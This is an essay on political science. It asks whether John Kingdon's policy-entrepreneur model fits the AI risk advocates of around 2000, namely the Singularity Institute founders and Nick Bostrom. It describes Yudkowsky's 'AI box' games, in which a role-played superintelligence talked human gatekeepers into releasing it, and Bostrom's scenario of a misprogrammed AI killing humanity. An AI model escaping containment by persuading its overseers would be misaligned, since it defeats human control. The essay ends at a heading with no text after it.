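# Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs and the AI risk advocates of around 2000

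## Kingdon's model and the people it is being applied to

A policy entrepreneur is someone who spends time, energy, reputation or money promoting a proposal in hope of a future return. The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the term its usual meaning in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a 1984 book about how subjects get the US federal government's attention. The theory that grew out of the book is known to political scientists as the multiple streams framework and is still in everyday use. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis present it in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* as a way to explain policymaking when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Practical guides also draw on it, including Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), which advises policymakers on getting their ideas adopted.

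Around 2000 a handful of people began organized advocacy about the danger that a machine more intelligent than human beings might wipe humanity out, which hardly anyone else was working on. Three of them founded a nonprofit, the Singularity Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, working separately, included the same danger in a general theory of threats to human survival. Like Kingdon's entrepreneurs, they put years of work and their own reputations behind an idea that almost nobody was asking for. But Kingdon's entrepreneurs sought to persuade officials and legislators, while these advocates mostly talked to researchers, philosophers and donors.

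### What Kingdon studied

Kingdon wanted to know why officials attend to some subjects and ignore others, and why, once a subject has their attention, they weigh a few courses of action and never look at the rest. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, note that he found it misleading to speak of "an idea whose time has come" as if the idea were unstoppable, because this leaves out the conditions that must all hold at the same time, briefly, before policy changes much.

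Kingdon treats agendas and alternatives, both named in his book's title, as separate puzzles. The governmental agenda is the list of subjects that officials and people close to them are paying serious attention to at a given time. The alternatives are the proposals they seriously consider for dealing with a subject on that list. If the rising cost of medical care is on the agenda, for instance, the alternatives might include hospital price controls and national health insurance. Kingdon also describes a shorter decision agenda of subjects that somebody is about to act on, such as a bill nearing a vote.

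Kingdon found that different people controlled agendas and alternatives. Presidents, their senior appointees and prominent members of Congress did most to set the agenda. The alternatives came largely from specialists the public never saw, including career civil servants, congressional staff, academics and analysts for interest groups. A president could get the whole government to discuss a subject and still have rather little say over which proposals it considered.

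Kingdon's evidence came mainly from 247 interviews on federal health and transport policy, which he carried out in four yearly rounds between 1976 and 1979. He asked congressional staff, civil servants, political appointees, lobbyists, journalists and consultants what problems they and those around them were working on and which proposals they took seriously. Because he went back every year, he could follow subjects as they rose and faded instead of relying on people's memories of finished episodes. He also carried out 23 case studies, and judged entrepreneurs to have been very or somewhat important in 15 of them and unimportant in only three.

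That is good evidence that individuals mattered in two policy fields in one national government. It is limited because Kingdon's own team judged who was important, and nearly everyone he interviewed already worked in or near the government. He had no chance to observe someone who spent years promoting an idea to an audience without officials.

### Three streams and a window

Kingdon described policymaking as three processes, which he called streams, that run at the same time and largely independently of one another. He drew on the garbage can model, a 1972 theory of choice in organizations. He rejected the textbook picture of government, in which officials notice a problem, ask for solutions and pick the best one.

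The problem stream is the process by which people come to see a condition as something the government ought to deal with. A worsening statistic, a disaster, or complaints about an existing programme can bring this about. Officials have time for only a fraction of the troubles they could attend to. Cairney and Zahariadis explain that in a crowded agenda, even a major event may produce no lasting attention unless it reinforces a worry that people already had at the back of their minds.

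The policy stream is where specialists work out proposals. Kingdon compared it to the primeval soup in which biologists suppose life began, with ideas floating about, bumping into one another and recombining. In a passage reprinted in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, he describes specialists trying out ideas over lunch, circulating papers and giving testimony, sometimes for years. He called this slow process of getting people used to an idea "softening up". Most ideas fail, and those that last tend to be technically workable, not too expensive and in keeping with the specialists' values. They also need some prospect of acceptance by the public and elected politicians.

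The politics stream includes the national mood, pressure from organized interests, and elections and the personnel changes that follow them. These determine whether people with authority have both a motive and an opportunity to act.

A policy window is a short period in which politics favours a proposal, so someone can attach it to a problem and push it through. Kingdon thought windows open when a problem becomes pressing or when politics shifts, most obviously when a new administration arrives. His entrepreneur's main work is coupling, which means joining the problem, the proposal and the favourable politics. Joining only two of them seldom gets far. A proposal tied to a real problem will usually stall if nobody in power wants to act, and a willing administration with no workable proposal soon turns to something else.

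Windows also close quickly, because officials decide they have dealt with the matter, give up after one failure, or leave their jobs. According to Cairney and Zahariadis, most windows for major change close before anyone uses them. Advocates therefore need a proposal ready beforehand, since there is no time to develop one while the window is open.

One of Kingdon's cases, the health maintenance organization, includes all of these parts. By 1970, officials saw the rapidly rising cost of Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes Congress had created in 1965, as a problem. Prepaid group practice, a possible remedy, had existed for decades. Under this arrangement, a patient pays a fixed yearly sum to a group of doctors, who then have no reason to run up the bill. The Nixon administration wanted a health initiative that would not commit it to a large new spending programme.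 Paul Ellwood, a physician from Minneapolis, brought the idea to officials at the federal health department and renamed it the health maintenance organization. President Nixon endorsed it in 1971, and Congress passed a law to support such organizations in 1973.

Ellwood connected an already recognized problem to an existing solution, prepaid practice, when an administration was looking for something to propose. On Kingdon's theory, that timing explains much of his success. Ellwood would probably have got nowhere with the same idea a few years earlier.

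### The Singularity Institute and Bostrom

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught 20-year-old writer on artificial intelligence, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. "Singularity" was a futurists' word for the point at which machines more intelligent than people begin to drive technical progress. The institute was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the founders stated its purpose in tax filings as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and this wording stayed in use until 2006.

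"Friendly", with a capital letter, was a technical term. The short introduction *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) describes a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out the design features and cognitive architecture that he thought would produce one. He thought an artificial mind would probably differ from a human mind in ways that depended partly on its designers' decisions, so the designers would have to build in benevolence.

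The institute's founders meant to build an AI beyond the human level, not only to warn about one. When the institute obtained charitable status, Yudkowsky (2001), in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, told a mailing list on 8 April that it could now accept tax-deductible donations. A longer version of the news, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, appeared on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned mainly with nanotechnology. In it, Yudkowsky gave the long-term purpose as designing and teaching the "seed AI", a program able to improve itself, that would become the first AI beyond the human level. His view of the danger was still changing. Timelines places between 2000 and 2003 his realization that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. So the institute was already raising money while its best-known founder was working out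 the argument now associated with it.

Bostrom, a philosopher, defined an existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002) as one in which an adverse outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This definition excludes a war or plague that kills millions but leaves the survivors able to rebuild. He sorted the possible disasters into types and ranked those that would cause sudden extinction roughly by how probable he thought they were.

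Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper "Existential Risks" listed "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that humanity lives in a computer simulation that gets switched off. His example was a machine told to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing everyone, including the person who asked the question. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the combined chance of existential disaster below 25%.

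The danger that both he and the institute described was therefore that people might create a machine far more capable than themselves, give it the wrong goals by mistake, and then be unable to correct them.

The documents make it fairly clear that the advocates addressed other AI projects, academics, futurists and donors. Foresight Institute readers learned that the Singularity Institute was "beginning to evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects". In the same month the Singularity Institute released a draft of its theory to "the academic and futurist communities" for open comment. Three years later it was still looking for money on a very small scale. In *The SIAI Voice* (2004), it asked major donors to match gifts up to a total of $10,000 to give Yudkowsky a subsistence salary.

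Bostrom, then in the philosophy department at Yale, first presented his paper in April 2001 at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto. In the institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he invited comments and wondered whether the text might become a white paper for the institute. The two efforts overlapped socially, and Bostrom thanks Brian Atkins, among others, for comments.

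Bostrom's 2002 paper has a section on government policy, in which he asked for more research and complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks. He also wanted greater public awareness, so that a "constructive political debate" about countermeasures could begin, and an international framework for sharing the costs. But the case for regulation that he worked through in detail was about nanotechnology. He counted superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, because he thought it would help with the other risks and people would have to face its dangers sooner or later anyway. The paper gave legislators reasons to worry about AI but proposed no measure on AI for them to vote on.

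In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) called the institute's failure to recognize the importance of the political process a fundamental error.

### Two claims under one name

Calling these advocates policy entrepreneurs may mean that Yudkowsky, the Atkinses and Bostrom behaved as Kingdon describes, investing their own resources in an idea and pressing it on others over a long period. It may instead mean that Kingdon's theory explains what happened to their cause, including when and why it gained ground. The second claim is much stronger, and evidence for the first does little to support it.

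Ellwood's case helps to separate describing an entrepreneur from explaining a policy change. If he had taken his proposal to an administration that had no use for a health initiative, he would have been just as much an entrepreneur, with the same persistence and the same idea, but his proposal would have failed. An explanation of the 1973 law also has to include the costs that were already rising and the administration's need for a programme. Cairney and Zahariadis list luck among the things an entrepreneur needs, along with knowledge, power and tenacity.

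The behavioural claim is also easy to make, perhaps too easy. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017) summarises a large number of studies as three things that effective entrepreneurs do: they frame a problem, have a solution ready, and exploit the moment when policymakers have a motive and an opportunity to choose it. Almost anybody with a cause does the first, and many do the second. Only the third ties the person to government, and the early documents of the Singularity Institute offer the least evidence for it. Cairney also complains that most scholars who use the framework do so superficially, without connecting its concepts to their results. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 substantial applications of the framework between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries.

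There are some events that the explanatory claim could explain. Timelines records that in the winter of 2005–06 the investor Peter Thiel matched donations to the institute up to $100,000, ten times the amount the institute had hoped to have matched in 2004. In December 2009 the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky for the first time. A donor and two leading researchers had begun to take seriously something that most of their peers ignored.

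Kingdon's theory explains changes of this sort only if a problem, a proposal and a favourable moment developed separately, there was a short window in which somebody could join them, and the timing of that window accounts for the timing of the result. Showing that persistent people came before the changes is not enough. If the cause advanced because one rich man liked it, or because computers improved until the worry looked less strange, the advocates may have had every personal trait of a policy entrepreneur, but the theory would not explain the advance. The absence of any AI law in those years is also only weak evidence for the theory. Kingdon would expect no law without a window, but anyone who knew that the advocates were not asking for a law would expect the same.

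The question is therefore whether the AI risk advocates of around 2000 only behaved like Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, or whether his theory also explains why their cause rose and stalled.

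## When a theory of government can be applied outside government

Kingdon's theory can explain the fortunes of the AI risk cause only if it still holds for people who mostly addressed researchers and donors. Political scientists faced a similar problem after the Second World War, when they began comparing political systems all over the world using terms that earlier scholars had developed for Western states. In *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, Giovanni Sartori (1970) complained that his colleagues had mostly fitted these terms to the new cases by making the terms vaguer, which he called conceptual stretching.

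Sartori's argument rests on a distinction from elementary logic. The extension of a concept is the set of things it applies to, and its intension is the set of properties a thing must have to count. The fewer properties a concept requires, the more things qualify, so a scholar who wants to cover more cases can openly drop a requirement. Mair (2008) describes this as lightening concepts so that they can travel. We learn less about each case from the new concept, but what we learn is still precise. Sartori pictured this as climbing a ladder of abstraction, and borrowed an example from the sociologist Neil Smelser. "Civil service" is useless for describing a society that has no formal state, while "administration" applies more widely and "staff" more widely still.

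Stretching is an attempt to cover more cases by blurring a concept's definition while keeping the word and all its associations. Sartori's example was "group". One school of political scientists described all politics in terms of groups but never explained what a group was not, so no researcher could have found a non-group. Such a word can serve as a chapter heading but has little other use. Sartori would accept a very broad concept, even one that nobody could define positively, as long as its users could name something it excluded. In *Comparing and Miscomparing*, Sartori (1991) later used "cat-dogs" as a nickname for the products of bad classification, classes whose members have too little in common for any general law to hold of them.

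The term "policy entrepreneur" can legitimately be broadened by dropping the requirement that the proposal be one for a government to adopt. It then covers anyone who spends their own resources promoting an idea in hope of a return. Bostrom and Yudkowsky fit that description, and so do missionaries and the founders of chess clubs. But Kingdon's theory does not carry over to the broader concept, because his account of when entrepreneurs succeed depends on features of government, such as new administrations and officials with the power to say yes. It would be conceptual stretching to drop the government and still claim that his explanation applies.

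The term "policy window" is even easier to apply too broadly. If a window is any period in which people became more receptive, then every success had one and no failure did, so nobody could find a counterexample.

Sartori's rules can also be applied too strictly. Cases often share most of a concept's features but lack one, and a scholar who rejects every such case may miss a good comparison. The absence of a legislature therefore shouldn't by itself rule out applying Kingdon's theory. Whether the theory applies depends on how much its explanation relies on a legislature.

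### The case for moving the model

Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, list five elements of Kingdon's work that they call universal, because they are abstract enough to apply to any case study:

- ambiguity: people can frame any policy problem in many ways
- competition for attention: few problems reach the top of an agenda
- imperfect selection: new information is hard to gather and easy to manipulate
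- limited time: people have to choose before they are clear about what they want
- non-linear choice: decisions follow neither a full rational calculation nor an orderly sequence of steps

All five conditions clearly hold for researchers and donors. A philosopher in 2000 could have treated intelligent machines as a puzzle about consciousness, a threat to jobs or a threat to human survival, and no donor had time to read every appeal. But it is hard to think of a human activity for which the conditions don't hold, since they exclude little besides a perfectly informed decision-maker with unlimited time. They justify trying Kingdon's model on academics, but they would equally justify trying it on a family choosing a holiday.

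A better argument is that Kingdon's streams derive from the garbage can model, and *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) based that model heavily on seven studies of universities.

Cohen, March and Olsen wrote about what they called organized anarchies. The members of such an organization have inconsistent or ill-defined aims, don't fully understand how it gets its results, and take part in its decisions only some of the time. Universities are the standard example. Professors disagree about what a university is for, nobody is sure what makes teaching work, and attendance at a committee depends on what else is happening that week.

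Problems, solutions, participants and choice opportunities flow through an organization of this kind more or less independently. A solution can exist before anyone has the problem it solves. Cohen and his co-authors give the example of the computer, which is somebody's product and needs a use. A choice opportunity is an occasion that calls for a decision, such as a contract to sign or a post to fill. It is the garbage can of the title, into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. A meeting to appoint one lecturer may turn into a quarrel about the future of the department, and the appointment goes through only when people have taken the quarrel to another meeting.

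Cohen and colleagues then turned a simplified version into a computer simulation. Each run lasted 20 time periods and had ten choices, ten decision-makers and 20 problems. One choice and two problems arrived in each of the first ten periods. After that the program followed three rules:

1. Each problem attaches itself to whichever open choice is closest to a decision, among those it has access to.
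2. Each decision-maker puts their energy into whichever choice is closest to a decision, among those they may take part in.
3. The organization makes a choice as soon as the energy spent on it equals or exceeds the total that its attached problems require.

The decision-makers had a total of 5.5 units of energy per period, of which 60% was effective, giving 66 effective units over a run. Under the lightest load, the 20 problems needed 22 units. Under the heaviest they needed exactly 66, so the organization could solve everything only if it wasted none of its effective energy. The researchers also varied who could take part in which choices, which problems had access to those choices, and how energy was spread between important and unimportant people, for a total of 324 runs.

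The simulated organizations made their choices in three ways. In "resolution" they worked on the problems attached to a choice until they had solved them. In "oversight" they chose quickly, before any problems were attached. In "flight" the problems moved to a more attractive choice, which made the original choice easy to make. On average an organization made nine of its ten choices and left 12.3 of its 20 problems unsolved. Only 40% of choices resolved any problems, and important choices did so less often than unimportant ones. In the runs with a hierarchy, organizations made 86% of the important choices that arrived early by oversight or flight.

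The simulation shows that a few simple rules are enough to produce an organization that constantly makes decisions but seldom solves its problems, though not that universities follow those rules. Cohen and colleagues thought the results had some face validity as a description of American higher education, but conceded that their predictions for particular kinds of university needed many further assumptions. They also named pure research as a setting where nobody should try to remove the conditions that produce garbage can decisions.

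Applying Kingdon's theory to academics is therefore partly a return to where the idea came from. One difference is that Cohen and his co-authors were describing the university as an organization that hires people and spends money, and so has occasions when it must make decisions. A research field is spread over hundreds of universities and has no meeting at which researchers decide to take a problem seriously.

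The other reason is that the simulation has no entrepreneur. Problems and decision-makers move by rule, and solutions appear only as the 60% figure that scales everyone's energy. Kingdon noted that the verbal version of the model leaves room for people who carry a favourite solution around, but it was in Washington that he found people who wait for the right moment and then deliberately join a solution to a problem. Howlett, McConnell and Perl observe in *Kingdon à la Carte* that Kingdon also saw more structure in the way the streams interact than the garbage can model had. So the disorder in his theory comes from the study of universities, while the entrepreneur, who matters most for the comparison with AI risk advocates, comes mainly from the study of government.

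### What scholars have used the model on

The first argument against applying Kingdon's model outside government is that its long record is nearly all governmental. Cairney and Jones reviewed 41 articles, most of them from a list that Nikolaos Zahariadis, a leading scholar of the framework, had drawn up to illustrate good work. Twenty dealt with national governments, ten of them with the United States. Thirteen dealt with states, regions or cities, and eight with international bodies (seven with the European Union and one with the United Nations). Cairney and Jones take this spread as evidence that Kingdon's concepts are portable. It is good evidence that the concepts can be moved from one government to another, but all of these settings have officials who can adopt a policy.

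Scholars had to adjust the model even when they applied it to other governments. Fifteen of the 41 articles revised its concepts to suit a new setting. Scholars of the European Union found that people there were unsure how to frame the problem and which part of the European Commission was responsible for a policy. Several studies of European countries and American states found that solutions often came from outside the political system, whereas Kingdon's specialists had mostly developed theirs inside it. Xufeng Zhu found that in China technical infeasibility, a handicap in Kingdon's account, helped bring about change. Cairney and Jones remark that this almost contradicts a key part of the approach, and that such studies should make scholars think about what they mean by "universal".

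The count of 311 applications comes from a larger review by Michael Jones and another group of colleagues, who started from 1,933 publications since 2000 that cited Kingdon's approach. Of the 311, 35% dealt with government below the national level, alone or together with national government. The other 1,622 publications mostly mentioned the approach in passing, which is how scholars cite most books, so the figures for the 311 are more informative. Only 34% of them discussed all five main concepts (the three streams, the entrepreneur and the window), and 39 articles stated clear hypotheses. In 31 articles the authors added their own concepts but made little attempt to connect them to anyone else's.

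The hand-picked articles did better on Kingdon's own terms, as one would expect. Cairney and Jones classed only three of the 41 as superficial uses. They complained more generally that few authors connected their findings to other theories of policymaking, so the case studies contributed little as a group. Only three of the 41 tested hypotheses, although two of those show that testing is possible. Michael Howlett, using Canadian data, found that windows following regular events such as elections were far more common than random ones. Scott Robinson and Warren Eller surveyed people involved in preventing school violence in Texas and found that the same people helped define the problem and develop solutions, which fits poorly with a theory that treats those as separate streams.

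DeLeo and colleagues brought the count up to date for 2014 to 2022. They found 3,459 citing articles and accepted 334 as applications, about one in ten, compared with about one in six in the earlier review. It would be rash to conclude that use had become more superficial, because they excluded any article whose abstract did not say that it applied the framework. Complaints about quality have continued all the same. The organizers of a 2025 conference panel, IPPA's *Multiple Streams Framework*, wrote that the framework's metaphorical language makes it easy to take up and has led to imprecise research. (IPPA is the International Public Policy Association.)

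The application in the update that comes closest to the AI case is a study of the International Olympic Committee, a private association, which DeLeo and colleagues cite among 38 studies of international and regional bodies. Kingdon's model can evidently be tried outside the state. But the committee has members, rules and votes, so an advocate who wants something from it knows who has to agree. This suggests that the important question is whether some identifiable body can adopt a proposal. Individual donors and university departments would meet that condition, but a whole research field probably would not.

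### Whose agenda it is

Whether a subject is scientific or political doesn't settle whether Kingdon's theory applies, because the theory is about whose attention an advocate is trying to get. A government can have a purely scientific project on its agenda, and academics can spend their careers studying government without any official taking notice.

The Human Genome Project is a good example of a scientific aim that fits Kingdon's theory without adaptation. In the mid-1980s Charles DeLisi, who ran the health and environmental research office of the US Department of Energy, began pressing for a project to read all of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA. His department already studied inherited damage from radiation, and its national laboratories had the computers and staff for a large technical job. Other supporters attached the same proposal to other problems. The biologist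 Renato Dulbecco argued in 1986 that the sequence would speed up cancer research. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, home of the Los Alamos laboratory, wanted new work for the national laboratories and championed the project in Congress.

Many biologists opposed the plan to sequence the human genome because they feared it would take money from smaller research grants. In 1988 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended a revised plan that put mapping the chromosomes ahead of full sequencing, included simpler organisms, and would cost about $200 million a year for some 15 years. By then Congress had begun to fund genome work at the National Institutes of Health as well as the Department of Energy. The project formally started in 1990.

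Most elements of Kingdon's theory are easy to find here. DeLisi had a solution that he and others could connect to several problems, specialists debated and changed it, and a senator had his own reasons to want it. Congress could also have refused the money, which would have been a clear failure. The policy window is less clear, because the funding grew over several annual budgets and it is hard to identify a brief moment when the chance might have been lost for good.

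That story can be told without redefining "agenda" or "policy", even though it was about molecular biology and many of the people in it were professors. The Singularity Institute's efforts to persuade other AI projects are different because Congress did not decide what those projects worked on. Bostrom's 2002 proposals for sharing the costs of reducing existential risk were about what governments should do, but publishing them in a philosophy paper did not put them in front of officials.

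### Four tests of transfer

An attempt to explain the AI risk cause with Kingdon's model ought to pass four tests.

We have to identify a counterpart in the new setting for every part of Kingdon's model that the explanation relies on, and we have to do so before looking at who succeeded. A donor who can sign a cheque is a plausible counterpart for an official who can approve a programme, but a general feeling that AI was becoming more interesting is too vague to count as a policy window. A case that passes only this test can still be described in Kingdon's vocabulary, though Howlett and colleagues warn that policy scholars easily confuse a metaphor with a model.

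**Causes.** The counterparts must affect one another as the originals do, which includes problems and proposals developing largely separately. If the same few people identified the danger, devised the remedy and paid for the work, we could still label their activities "problem", "policy" and "politics", but we would be giving three names to one process. The Texas study shows that a case inside government can also fail to meet this condition.

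Someone must be able to describe, in advance, an observation that would count against the model. For example, an explanation based on policy windows would be weakened if support for AI risk research grew steadily for years, with no period in which an opportunity opened and might have been lost. Sartori made this demand of concepts, and here it is applied to a whole theory. Only 39 of the 311 applications stated clear hypotheses, so many studies of actual governments would struggle to meet this standard. If the AI case fails only this test, the fault may lie more with the model than with its use outside government.

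Kingdon's model has to explain something that other explanations, such as a donor's enthusiasm or better computers, would not. It would have to show why a gain came in one year when the money and the technology would have allowed it in another.

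## Whether the advocates meet the definition of a policy entrepreneur

Kingdon defined policy entrepreneurs as people, inside or outside government, distinguished by their "willingness to invest their resources" for some later gain, as people do when they start a business. Those resources are time, energy, reputation and sometimes money. Mintrom quotes this definition, from page 122 of Kingdon's book, in *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?* On the same page, Kingdon also called them "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas", which Petridou, Sparf and colleagues (2024) treat as his definition in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*.

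Later in the book, Kingdon wrote that successful entrepreneurs have some claim to a hearing, have political connections or negotiating skill, and are persistent. He thought persistence probably mattered most. His definition doesn't require any of these traits, so someone who lacks all of them can still be a policy entrepreneur, though Kingdon would expect that person to fail.

### What they invested and what they hoped to gain

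Yudkowsky invested mostly time. Timelines dates the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to November 1996, when he was 17. Before the institute existed, he had also written a design for a superhuman AI and a plan for creating one. He worked on the subject full time near the height of the internet boom, when a gifted young programmer could have earned a good deal elsewhere. He had hardly any professional reputation to risk, since he had attended neither high school nor college and had no post in AI research.

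Brian and Sabine Atkins supplied the founding money and helped run the institute. It began accepting donations only in April 2001, more than eight months after its founding, so it might not have existed without the Atkinses.

Bostrom risked his reputation by writing about extinction by superintelligence. He had finished his doctorate at the London School of Economics in 2000, and young philosophers at that stage usually try to look safe to hiring committees. He did have other work to fall back on, because in 2002 he also published *Anthropic Bias*, a book on how to reason from evidence that we could have only if we existed to observe it. The book was unusual but recognizably philosophy, and he could probably have built a career on it if nobody had cared about existential risk.

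All four people invested their own resources. The next condition is that they hoped for a return. Kingdon counted material gains such as a job or promotion, the satisfaction of seeing a policy one believes in adopted, and the enjoyment of taking part.

The advocates mainly wanted a particular future. Yudkowsky wanted a benevolent AI smarter than humans to exist, and Bostrom wanted humanity to survive and fulfil its potential. Bostrom's career later benefited, since he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, but he could hardly have counted on that in 2000.

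Human survival is an unusual return on an investment because people who contributed nothing would benefit as much as those who did the work. Economists would expect nearly everyone to leave such work to others. The company of people with the same interest may help explain why a few took it on. Yudkowsky ran two mailing lists, begun in 1999 and 2000, where anyone who wrote about superintelligence could expect an interested reply. This is a guess about motives, but Kingdon's condition that entrepreneurs hope for a return doesn't depend on it, since people rarely promote an idea without hoping to gain something.

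Petridou and colleagues draw a more useful distinction between proactive entrepreneurs, who look for a chance to promote something they already want, and reactive ones, who act because outside pressure leaves them little choice. Their example of a reactive entrepreneur is a Swedish official who faced a forest fire of unprecedented size in 2014 and had to find a solution quickly. Nobody was pressing the AI risk advocates to act, so they were about as proactive as entrepreneurs can be.

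### A proposal or an idea

Kingdon's phrase about "the prominence of ideas" makes it much easier for Bostrom to qualify. Bostrom's 2002 paper didn't propose any measure on AI to legislators, but he was clearly trying to make existential risk a more prominent subject. Yudkowsky had something closer to a proposal in the "SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI", which the institute published in June 2001 and which other AI projects could in principle have adopted.

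Mintrom's own definition is narrower than the one he quotes. He describes policy entrepreneurs as energetic people who work with others "in and around government" to promote policy innovations. Yudkowsky and the Atkinses did not work in or around government, and Bostrom at most addressed it from a distance. None of the four therefore meets Mintrom's definition, but all of them meet Kingdon's if we explicitly drop his assumption that the audience is official. Two standard definitions thus lead to opposite conclusions about the same people, which is a slight problem for the concept.

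### The claim to a hearing

Kingdon thought a claim to a hearing came from expertise, an ability to speak for others (as the head of a large interest group can), or a position of decision-making authority. Ellwood was a doctor talking about medical care, and DeLisi ran the federal office that would pay for part of the genome work, so even officials who disliked their proposals had a reason to listen.

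An AI researcher in 2000 had no comparable reason to listen to Yudkowsky. He had published no peer-reviewed research and built no notable AI system. The institute represented no large membership, and neither he nor the Atkinses had authority over anyone's research. The Atkinses' money could get the attention of people who needed it, but the institute, which later struggled to pay one subsistence salary, had little to offer a university laboratory.

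Bostrom was in a better position because his doctorate and post at Yale gave him a claim on philosophers' attention, and he had some training in computational neuroscience. But he was not an AI researcher, and a computer scientist could reasonably have asked why a philosopher's views on badly programmed machines deserved special weight.

Mintrom notes that credibility depends on context, and Yudkowsky had plenty of it among futurists. People on the transhumanist mailing lists read his long technical documents and argued with him. In May 2000 he hurried to release a new version of his AI design in time for a Foresight Institute gathering. So he had a claim to a hearing from people already interested in the future of intelligence, but almost none from the researchers whose habits he wanted to change.

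Advocates without credentials can sometimes get a hearing by showing that their idea works, which Mintrom calls leading by example. Foundations, for instance, have paid for pilot programmes in school vouchers and health insurance so that nervous legislators could see a working version before voting for a larger one.

Yudkowsky did try to demonstrate the danger, though not his remedy. He used his "AI box" experiments to challenge some people's belief that a superintelligent machine would be harmless if its makers kept it in a sealed computer and only talked to it. He played the machine in a text conversation, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could let it out. Timelines lists two such games in 2002 and another in 2005, and the gatekeeper released the AI every time. This is striking because the volunteers knew they only had to keep saying no. But Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret,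 so outsiders could not judge what had persuaded the gatekeepers, and three games with people from his own circle were unlikely to impress a sceptical professor.

The advocates could not run a pilot of Friendly AI, because nobody knew how to build a self-improving AI of any kind. Even if someone had managed it, a trial would have carried the risk that Yudkowsky was worried about, whereas a school voucher programme can be closed if it goes badly.

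The advocates' best remedy was to share Bostrom's standing. He and the physicist Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008, and Yudkowsky contributed chapters. Yudkowsky's argument could now reach readers who would never have opened a document on the institute's website. But this came about eight years after the institute's founding, and it depended on Bostrom, one of the few academics who already agreed that the subject was important.

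### Connections, negotiation and persistence

The advocates were well connected to one another but not to the people with power over AI research. Mintrom describes a group that promoted school choice in Minnesota, in which outsiders with ideas worked closely with experienced legislators who knew parliamentary procedure in detail. He also reports research he did with Sandra Vergari showing that ties to other places help entrepreneurs find and spread ideas, while ties to local decision-makers help them get the ideas adopted. The Singularity Institute had outsiders with ideas, but nobody on its founding team could do within a computer science department what the legislators did in Minnesota.

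Negotiators need something to trade. Mintrom compares entrepreneurs to politicians who do a favour now in expectation of one later, and who offer extra benefits to people who stand to lose from a change. It is hard to see what the institute could have offered an AI project for following its guidelines, which would have meant extra work to prevent a disaster that most researchers did not expect.

The institute seems to have recognized some of this. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told one of his mailing lists that the institute needed an executive director, and in 2004 it appointed Tyler Emerson. Timelines credits Emerson's leadership with the institute's move from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area and the start of the Singularity Summit, a conference first held at Stanford in 2006. If that is right, much of the institute's skill with connections came from an employee hired four years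 after its founding.

Persistence is the trait that fits the advocates best. Yudkowsky changed his methods repeatedly but stayed with the cause. He marked large parts of his "Plan to Singularity" obsolete within nine months of publishing it, and the institute cancelled its project to create a programming language, Flare, in 2003. In 2009 he was finishing a long series of essays on rationality that he hoped would bring in able recruits. Bostrom was also still writing about superintelligence more than a decade after his 2002 paper.

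### Writers, donors and builders

The definition is harder to apply to people who did only part of the work. Petridou and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, say that entrepreneurs in public life find an unmet need and a way of meeting it, bear some risk in promoting it, and build a team.

The British mathematician I. J. Good contributed mainly by writing. In 1965 he argued that a machine able to design better machines would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. This claim contained much of the later argument, 35 years before the institute was founded. But Good started no organization to promote it and made his career in statistics. He supplied an idea that entrepreneurs could later use, but counting him as one would mean counting everyone who writes an influential paper. Bostrom, by contrast, took his paper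 to the Foresight Institute and recruited other scholars to the subject.

Kingdon's definition seems to include a donor who only gives money, because money is one of the resources he lists. But a rich entrepreneur may do much more, as Robert Klein did. Klein, a property developer whom Mintrom discusses, led the campaign for Proposition 71, a 2004 California ballot measure to fund research on stem cells from human embryos. A 2002 state law had permitted the research but provided no new money for it. Klein persuaded existing groups to work together, got universities to help draft the measure, and spoke publicly about his son's diabetes.

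The Atkinses fall somewhere between Klein and an ordinary donor. They co-founded the institute, and Brian Atkins knew the subject well enough to comment on Bostrom's paper. Someone who only donated in response to one of the institute's appeals is better described as a supporter, because otherwise the term "policy entrepreneur" would cover anyone who has ever given to a campaigning charity.

Another reason Yudkowsky is a hard case is that he wanted to build the technology he was warning about. This doesn't disqualify him, since DeLisi's own department stood to run much of the genome project. But DeLisi needed Congress to agree, while Yudkowsky's plan for a seed AI needed money and very good programmers and did not require any authority to adopt a policy. In that part of his work he resembles the founder of a technology company looking for investors, though he resembles Kingdon's entrepreneur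 when he tries to get other AI projects to adopt the institute's guidelines.

Until 2006 the institute's official purpose was only to create a Friendly AI. In 2007 it added a second aim, fostering a research community, which depends much more on persuading other people.

### Is the term too loose, and do scholars only study winners?

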